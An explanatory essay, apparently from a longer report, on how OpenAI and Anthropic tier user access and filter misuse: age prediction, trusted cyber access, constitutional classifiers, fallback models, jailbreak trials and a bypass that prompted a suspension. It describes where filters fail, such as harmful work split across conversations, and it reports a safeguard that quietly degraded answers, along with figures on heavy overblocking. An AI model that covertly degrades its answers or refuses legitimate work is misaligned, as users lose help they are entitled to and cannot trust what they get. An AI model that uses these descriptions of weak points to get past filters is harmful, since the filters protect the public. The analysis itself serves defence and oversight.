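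Monitoring across accounts also requires the provider to compare information about many innocent people. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and matched other metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The same methods could identify an ordinary customer who expected to be anonymous.

Anthropic's September report describes forwarded requests from people who thought they were using Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models. One was an engineer whose messages contained working credentials from several Chinese companies. These people had never agreed to send their data to Anthropic and could not have known that its investigators might examine it.

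A provider can start with less sensitive information, such as timing, payment details and the amount of text. It can compare prompts automatically and let staff read them only when several signals point to the same group of accounts. Because a thief could use identity documents for fraud, the provider should request them only from accounts with strong signs of abuse and delete the copies once it has recorded the result of the check.

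## ChatGPT: limits that depend on who is asking

Anthropic asks some customers to prove their identity after their accounts behave suspiciously. OpenAI goes further and uses what it knows about a person to decide which requests ChatGPT will answer. Accounts that probably belong to teenagers get stricter content rules, and approved security specialists get looser ones. The risk tier depends on the user as well as the application, so two people can send ChatGPT the same prompt and get different answers.

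A crash diet is more dangerous for a 14-year-old than for most adults, so a young user raises *M*, the harm done by a miss in the blocking rule. Code that breaks into a company's website is less likely to end in a crime if the company hired the person asking for it, so verification lowers the probability of harm. ChatGPT cannot reliably learn either fact from the conversation, because anyone can type "I'm 35" or "I'm a security tester", so OpenAI attaches the user's status to the account.

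### Guessing a user's age

OpenAI announced age prediction in September 2025 and began introducing it on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The EU was to follow some weeks later because of regional requirements. OpenAI had faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025 (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). It also wanted to relax its rules for adults, so it had to tell them apart from teenagers. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had said adults would get access to some previously restricted content.

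According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the prediction model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user discusses. The prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up. It can also change, so someone who has used the adult version for months may be moved to ChatGPT for Teens.

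The teen version reduces exposure to:

- graphic violence and gore
- viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour
- sexual, romantic or violent role play
- depictions of self-harm
- extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting and body shaming

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, to apply age limits itself, so the limits do not depend entirely on separate filters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of a test for users under 18. The test consists of unusually hard cases, so its results do not measure how often ordinary teenagers get past the limits.

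A limit on depictions of self-harm would be dangerous if it made ChatGPT turn away a teenager who asks for help. OpenAI designed Astra to respond to signs of distress by encouraging the user to contact a parent, counsellor or other trusted person. Parents can choose to be notified if the system detects acute distress, but they cannot read the conversations.

### When the guess is uncertain or wrong

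If OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it applies the teen limits by default. Whether that is sensible depends on the request. Suppose we rate the severity of a wrong refusal as 1, and of a harmful answer as 9 for an adult and 99 for a teenager. If an answer has a 2% chance of causing harm, blocking it is worthwhile when the average severity of that harm exceeds 49, which means there is more than a 44% chance that the user is a teenager. If the answer has a 5% chance of causing harm, that threshold falls to about 11%.

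ChatGPT puts the whole account in one version or the other, so the same age threshold applies to every subject. If there is a 30% chance that the user is a teenager, ChatGPT will be either too strict about the first answer or too lenient about the second.

Adults misjudged as teens can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. They open the age setting in their account and, depending on the country, take a live selfie, upload a government ID or do both. If Persona confirms they are 18 or older, ChatGPT removes the teen limits and OpenAI stops predicting their age. In January, OpenAI promised that misjudged users would "always" have a fast way to correct the mistake. On its current help page, OpenAI guarantees this option to adults whose accounts move into the teen version after an updated prediction, and tells other people to check whether their settings offer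 it.

OpenAI says on the same page that age prediction "is not perfect", but it gives no error rate there. To see why the rate matters, suppose that 10% of a hypothetical one million accounts belong to teenagers. If the system recognises 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it would put 90,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults in the teen version and leave 10,000 teenagers in the adult one. A third of the people under teen limits would be adults, and they could easily include a teacher who asks about homework every afternoon.

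The mistake is a nuisance for most of those adults, who keep their accounts but lose a few kinds of content until they verify their age. Because *F*, the harm from a false positive, is therefore low, there is good reason to treat a user as a teenager when the prediction is uncertain. The 10,000 missed teenagers are a more serious problem because they have no reason to report the error. They are protected only by the rules that apply to everyone, such as the rule against encouraging users to depend on the chatbot.

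### What ordinary users cannot get

Security work is harder to divide into safe and unsafe requests, because defenders need many of the same techniques as attackers. A company that learns of a flaw in its software may want a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows whether someone could use the flaw to break in, and a criminal would want the same program.

OpenAI began a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and now calls the access it grants "Daybreak". People outside the programme can still get help with defence. The public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews code for security problems but does not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The public version also restricts agents from searching for flaws on a large scale.

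A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology and sends them to a second model. That model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. Because it checks the response, it is partly an output guardrail. Astra can also refuse by itself, as a result of its training.

These checks block a lot of legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary safeguards completed only 2.4% of the useful defensive tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards would cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and might interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

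If OpenAI considers a user higher-risk, for example after repeated attempts to chain exploits together, it can switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most requests useful to both attackers and defenders. It may also prompt the user to apply for trusted access, since a professional tester and a criminal can leave similar records.

### Removing a filter or changing the model

Since August, Daybreak has had two levels, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removed the separate security filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less. The table shows the share of requests that each completed in OpenAI's tests.

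| Kind of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | – |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | – |
| Advanced requests, such as bypassing a login | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

The separate filters probably caused most of the refusals in the first two rows, because Blue made such a large difference there. Removing the filters made little difference in the last row, because the model itself had learned to refuse. One request in that test asked for a Mac program that bypasses the password prompts protecting Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused it with and without the filters. An older security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also refused it, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it.

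An operator that wants to give trusted users more freedom therefore has to find out which layer is blocking their requests. The operator can quickly switch off a guardrail, but may need a different model if the refusal comes from training.

### Stricter rules for the strongest GPT-6 models

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk. A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. The disasters OpenAI considers include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

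The first people with full access to Astra's security abilities included the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to widen access through Blue, and its launch tests looked promising for defenders: Blue raised Astra's completion of proof-of-concept exploits from 2.4% to 92%. By the end of November, however, OpenAI required more than Blue for its strongest general models:

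| Model | No special access | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

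Blue by itself brings fewer refusals only on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. These three all have the lower rating of "High". The blocking rule suggests why a higher rating might call for stricter vetting. In this example, the shares of malicious requests are invented and a wrong refusal costs 1:

| User | Malicious requests | Less capable model (*M* = 999, block above 0.1%) | Critical model (*M* = 9,999, block above 0.01%) |
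|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 0.5% | Block | Block |
| Blue | 0.02% | Answer | Block |
| Red | 0.002% | Answer | Answer |

The result for Blue users depends heavily on *F*. A refusal that delays a security patch may do ten times as much harm as one that spoils a hobby project. With *F* = 10, the threshold for the Critical model rises to about 0.1%, and Blue users should get their answers. Whether to exclude them from Astra's security abilities therefore depends on both the value of their work and how many criminals might be among them.

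### How specialists qualify, and what stays blocked

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18 and verify their identity. Since September, they have also had to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small device for signing in. Organisations describe their security work, the tasks they want help with and the workspace they intend to use. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval.

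Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must also switch it on. This is a good precaution because an employee who uses the same account to summarise a report does not need a model that refuses fewer requests to write exploits.

Even verified users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they cannot share their access or build it into a product for customers. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* lists stealing credentials, deploying malware and breaking into other people's systems among the activities OpenAI continued to block for verified users of those earlier models.

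If a tester pastes in a web address, the model usually cannot check whether the site's owner agreed to the test, so OpenAI relies partly on signed declarations and continued monitoring.

### One request from three users

Suppose somebody writes, "Pretend to be a stranger flirting with me online who gets me to open an infected file. Write the messages and the file." The table shows what OpenAI's published rules imply for three users who send this request, although a real model might respond differently.

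| User | The messages | The file |
|---|---|---|
| Teenager | Declines the romantic role play and explains how to recognise the scam | Refuses |
| Adult without special access | Plays the scene | Refuses and explains how to avoid such files |
| Specialist at a company with Red access | Plays the scene | May write a test file for an authorised exercise on the company's own computers |

The teenager and the ordinary adult get different answers about the messages because *M* is higher for the teenager. A flirtatious chatbot could upset a 14-year-old or encourage an unhealthy attachment, while most adults would treat the scene as a game or a useful warning. ChatGPT gives neither of them the file because it has no good evidence that either would use it safely.

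The specialist gets the file because misuse is less likely. Companies run exercises like this to test whether staff will open a suspicious attachment. But if the specialist adds that the target is a former partner, ChatGPT should refuse regardless of the account's access level, because harm is then too likely for verification to justify providing the file.

ChatGPT also treats age and expertise separately. A 17-year-old cannot apply for Daybreak, even if they are a skilled programmer, and ChatGPT can still mistakenly place a 50-year-old security expert in the teen version.

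### The privacy cost of proving identity

Privacy advocates could object that adults should not have to show their faces or passports to use a chatbot normally. OpenAI has limited the intrusion. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives the user's date of birth or an age estimate but not the image. People can cover the ID number before uploading the document, and those who would rather not verify can keep using the teen version.

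That last option is fair to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but less so to a novelist who writes violent scenes. Age prediction also reduces privacy, because it draws on what people talk about and when they are awake. A user who objects can end the predictions by verifying their age, but this requires giving Persona a selfie or an ID. The arrangement would be easier to defend if OpenAI published how often it mistakes adults for minors, since each mistake pressures someone to hand over these details.

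Security firms may need to show the model a client's unpatched code, but Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, a separate arrangement that limits what OpenAI stores. A firm with strict duties to its clients should settle what OpenAI will store before it uploads anything.

### Stolen and borrowed accounts

Verification establishes who opened an account, but somebody else may use it later. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A few stolen accounts could undo careful vetting. Suppose 10,000 approved accounts each send one exploit request a day, and criminals take over five of them and send 20 requests a day from each. The criminals would then send about 1% of all requests, far more than the 0.02% in the example for Blue users.

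The hardware keys are as important as the background checks, because a criminal who steals only a password cannot sign in without the physical device. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from network addresses that the organisation has registered.

Lending an account is harder to prevent, because the account holder can sign in for the borrower or pass on the answers. OpenAI forbids lending and can look for suspicious use. A sudden change in working hours or in the kind of software being tested would justify asking questions, although a consultant with a new client could produce the same change.

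### Independent researchers

Many people who find security flaws do not work for a large company. Red is closed to individual applicants, with a few exceptions, so even an honest, skilled freelance researcher may be unable to use Astra for advanced work. The partner programme seems to help mainly established firms. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that can build the models into their security products.

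OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) argues that advanced abilities should reach defenders broadly, while "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Individuals can use GPT-6 Sol and Luna through Blue, which should be enough for much ordinary work. An organisation is also easier to hold responsible, because it has contracts, administrators and a reputation to lose. Anthropic likewise reserves its Mythos models for approved organisations.

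Even so, employment is a rough guide to trustworthiness, because a large company can employ a careless tester and a freelancer may have spent years reporting flaws responsibly. OpenAI could give such a freelancer temporary access for one named project, with the written consent of whoever maintains the software. That would make it easier to check that the work stays within its agreed limits, and a mistaken approval would expire when the project ends.

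## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: filters for dangerous capabilities

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and has strict filters, while Claude Mythos 5 is available to approved organisations and has some of those filters lifted. OpenAI similarly relaxes ChatGPT's security filters for approved users.

The model belongs in the highest risk tier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also considered it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost any human expert.

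### One model, two sets of filters

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the bulk copying of Claude's abilities). When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic lifts the filters separately for each subject. Members of Project Glasswing, a group of security teams and infrastructure providers, got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version with the cybersecurity filters but without the biology and chemistry ones. Keeping the other filters on limits the damage from a mistaken approval, with little inconvenience to someone like a vaccine researcher, who rarely needs to write exploits.

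Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic extended the filter to most of biology and chemistry for Fable 5 because it was worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research, and its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, the model did better than software built for working with proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic had not specifically trained it for the task.

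### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because they learn from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic makes one in four steps:

1. People write the rules in ordinary language. For example, a recipe for mustard is fine, but one for mustard gas is not.
2. Claude uses the rules to write large numbers of example prompts and answers, both allowed and forbidden.
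3. Anthropic varies the examples by translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. It trains a classifier on the results, together with harmless questions that teach the classifier not to block too much.

If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

The first version dates from early 2025 and had separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, in which 86% worked on an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% on a protected one. The classifiers increased compute by 23.7%. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

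Human attackers did better in a public trial that February, in which 339 people tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. None succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four did over the next two. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

Checking prompts and answers separately was a weakness. "Use the second one, but wait an hour first" could be advice about wood varnish or poison, depending on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and then checks the answer in that context as the model writes it. The new classifier, which is partly an output guardrail, cut the rate of serious successful attacks by more than half but cost 50% more to run.

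To reduce computation, the team added a linear probe as a first check. It multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Like Alibaba's PGuard, it reuses numbers the model has already calculated. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

In a one-month trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the system used their combined scores to flag 0.05% of requests. If the system had refused every exchange the probe passed on, it would have refused about 110 times as many. Combining the scores also helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

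The table compares the four systems the team tested. An attack counts as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks per million attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
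| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most convincing result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system costs about 1% as much to run as the model it protects. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 test. The drop is about a third when measured against the oldest system in the table, and the two-stage system without a probe refused fewer requests than the final system.

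The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table, because testers found only one serious attack in 198,000 attempts. If the system were no harder to break than the oldest one, they would find 3.7 on average, but would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that none exists.

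### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic's guide to the cybersecurity filters, published after Fable 5's return in July, divides requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

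| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to recognise legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, although the margin catches some |

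The margin protects against classifier errors and partial jailbreaks. If the classifier judges a dangerous request to be slightly safer than it is, it will probably still block it. A jailbreak that gets a little way past the filter may give the attacker only answers to the harmless requests in the margin.

The margin amounts to a very low threshold in the blocking rule, and the fallback to Opus 4.8 justifies setting it even lower. Almost every request near such a threshold is harmless, so the filter will produce many false positives even when it works perfectly.

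### Fallback in practice

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average, a much higher figure than the 0.05% of requests refused in the earlier trial. The two figures are not directly comparable because a session can contain many requests, but the main reason for the difference is probably that Fable 5's filters cover far more subjects. The trial's filter covered only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

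The average is also a poor guide to any one user's experience. Someone writing marketing copy may never see a fallback, while a biologist could have seen one in nearly every conversation. Benchmarks show how uneven the effect was. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers, which moved it from second place to 94th. If the higher figure is its accuracy on only the questions it answered, it refused about 40% of the full set.

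The benchmark is harsher than ordinary use, where Opus 4.8 would have tried to answer. Another test, Agents' Last Exam, allowed fallbacks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that fell back to it. The overall score of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks fell back. A fallback therefore lowers the user's chance of success, but much less than a refusal does.

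Fallback is only as safe as the model that takes over. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic has to recheck this whenever it changes the fallback model, and by August biology questions were going to the newer Opus 5. A stronger fallback model is better for harmless users, but it also brings attackers closer to what they want.

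### Complaints and a hidden safeguard

Another of Fable 5's safeguards was harder to notice. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model gave degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. This safeguard has the same drawback as secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers.

Anthropic soon changed this. In the week of 11 June, it began openly sending the flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and returning codes that a developer's software could read, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website. A company's program can use such a code to retry the request on another model or mark the answer for review. Attackers can also see from the notice that an attempt has failed, which makes it easier to revise the attack. That risk is reasonable to accept for the sake of being honest with everyone else, and Anthropic assumes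 in its later tests that attackers get this information.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Three Stakeholders, One Safeguard Update* says developers were still having legitimate requests flagged after the change, and that no independent group had evaluated the classifier.

### The June suspension and the July return

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Researchers at Amazon later found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

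After learning of the report, the US government applied export controls to both models on 12 June, barring access by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8 and two models from other companies found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and inexpensive. If Anthropic is right, the technique had reached only the safety margin, and a criminal could have got the same help from other models. But Anthropic had a strong reason to prefer this interpretation, because its best products were offline at the time.

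The government approved the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong.

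The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it is little evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not publish how many more. This made Fable 5 worse for developers who had never tried to misuse it, although Anthropic itself said the bypass that prompted the change gave attackers nothing new.

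Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that scores 0 on the first factor scores 0 overall.

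Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon technique would probably score close to zero for the same reason. A shared scale might have helped the government choose a milder response, if someone other than the model's developer had done the scoring.

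### The August narrowing

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results and symptoms or use it to study biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

Anthropic had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised constitution, and retrained the classifier. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Fable 5 still could not be used for professional biology research or drug development.

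Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it did not give a detection rate. Outsiders cannot tell from the 85% drop in blocked questions whether the narrower classifier misses more dangerous requests than the old one did, because blocking 85% fewer questions at random would produce the same drop.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's system card says the new model was better at hacking, so the company kept a wide safety margin. But it also changed the filter to let any user search for vulnerabilities in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The filter still blocks such searches in compiled programs, the version that computers run, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have only the compiled version.

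This distinction helps defenders more than changing the threshold would. A company normally has the source code of its own software, so its staff can look for flaws without applying for special access. The distinction is imperfect because attackers can also read open-source code, and some legitimate researchers study compiled programs.

Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. The classifiers probably caused most of the remaining false positives. Without the production filters, the model refused none of the harmless prompts in Anthropic's test of sensitive subjects.

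Outside testers found the filters difficult to get past. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers got one by combining material from Fable 5.1 with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results on their own. Still, a filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project split across several conversations.

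Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get useful information for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded with two, both dual-use. Neither company's test measured how many ordinary requests the filters blocked.

Version 5.2 came out on 9 November with the same division between Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for Mythos through two recently expanded programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. For a drug company, approval for Mythos is likely to matter more than any adjustment to Fable's filter, because its work is in the area that Anthropic intends to keep blocking for the public.

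### Thirty days of stored traffic

A classifier that examines one exchange at a time cannot detect a pattern spread across 50. Anthropic therefore began storing all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from business customers who used the models through other cloud companies. It promised to use the data only for safety, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records also help Anthropic find harmless requests that its filters flagged.

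Many businesses had used Claude under "zero data retention", meaning Anthropic did not keep their prompts or answers. Banks and hospitals have strict duties about who may hold their data, and letting another company hold it can mean changing contracts and notifying customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also warned that data stored for safety monitoring might become visible to governments.

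Anthropic changed its approach after these objections. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a business keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and reports them to the business, whose staff review them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

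The system suits a bank that wants to know whether a thief is using an employee's account. It is weaker if the people misusing the model also receive the report, so Anthropic needs to be careful about who can have it. A shared record is also more useful against an attacker who uses several companies' accounts, because no single customer can see the whole pattern.

Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention until the new system was ready. This exception weakens the claim that records must be kept for 30 days for every customer, but it is consistent with treating customers differently according to risk. A large bank with its own security team is less likely to be planning an attack than someone who opened an account yesterday with a prepaid card.

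### Is so much overblocking justified?

Anthropic bases its case on how hard it is to tell beneficial biology research from harmful research. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. A skilled attacker can make a dangerous request look like this kind of work. US intelligence agencies believe that several governments probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

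A rough calculation shows why such a small risk can justify so many fallbacks. Suppose one flagged biology question in 10,000 comes from someone who wants to make a weapon. Suppose Fable's answer would give one in 100 of these people important help that they couldn't get from the weaker model, and one in 100 of those helped would then carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed. The chance that any one answer leads to an attack is then one in 100 million. If each fallback wastes a minute of a harmless user's time, 100 million fallbacks waste about 190 years, or two to three lifetimes. With these invented figures, blocking is worthwhile if the attack would kill more than a few people.

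The result depends on the kind of question. Someone who asks what their cholesterol level means is far less likely to be making a weapon, and the answer would not help them if they were. A vaccine researcher who cannot use the best model may lose months, and patients may die waiting for the research. The calculation supports a wide margin around virology much better than it supports blocking nearly all of biology.

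Critics can point to August as evidence that Anthropic blocked too much. If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, most of the biology fallbacks in June and July added nothing to safety. Anthropic answers that the more precise classifier did not exist yet, and that waiting for it would have delayed Fable 5 for weeks or months. During that time, only the approved organisations could have used the model, even for the many tasks unrelated to biology.

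That is a good argument for a temporary filter, as long as the company keeps narrowing it. It is less persuasive for cybersecurity, where blocking a request can cause harm by delaying a patch. Blocking also does little to stop an attacker if weaker models can find the same flaw. Fable 5.1's rule on source code partly addresses this objection.

The complaint about independent evaluation is partly out of date, since a US government centre and several outside companies have tested the filters, though they mostly looked for ways to get past them. Anthropic could answer its critics better if, with every change to the filters, it published the false positive rate on ordinary biology and security work and the missed-attack rate on a fixed set of dangerous requests. The requests could stay secret.

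### The November pause

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to give researchers time to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

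In August, Anthropic defended its broad filters as better than holding Fable 5 back. It has now chosen to hold back its next models. The two decisions are easier to reconcile because the public loses less this time. Without Fable 5, users would have had to make do with Opus 4.8. They now have Fable 5.2, so while they wait they miss out only on its successor's improvements. A more capable model could also do more damage if its filters failed.

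The pause is safer than a wide margin because attackers have no public filter to get past. But it also blocks every harmless request to the new model, so it overblocks more than a wide margin does. Outsiders will find it hard to judge when the filters are good enough unless Anthropic publishes its target detection and false positive rates.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came as Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, and that its shares rose on the news. Investors did not seem to think the delay would harm the company much.

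A pause by one company achieves less if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the danger of misuse depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them". He proposes legislation that would require AI companies to assess their models' risks and submit to testing and audits.
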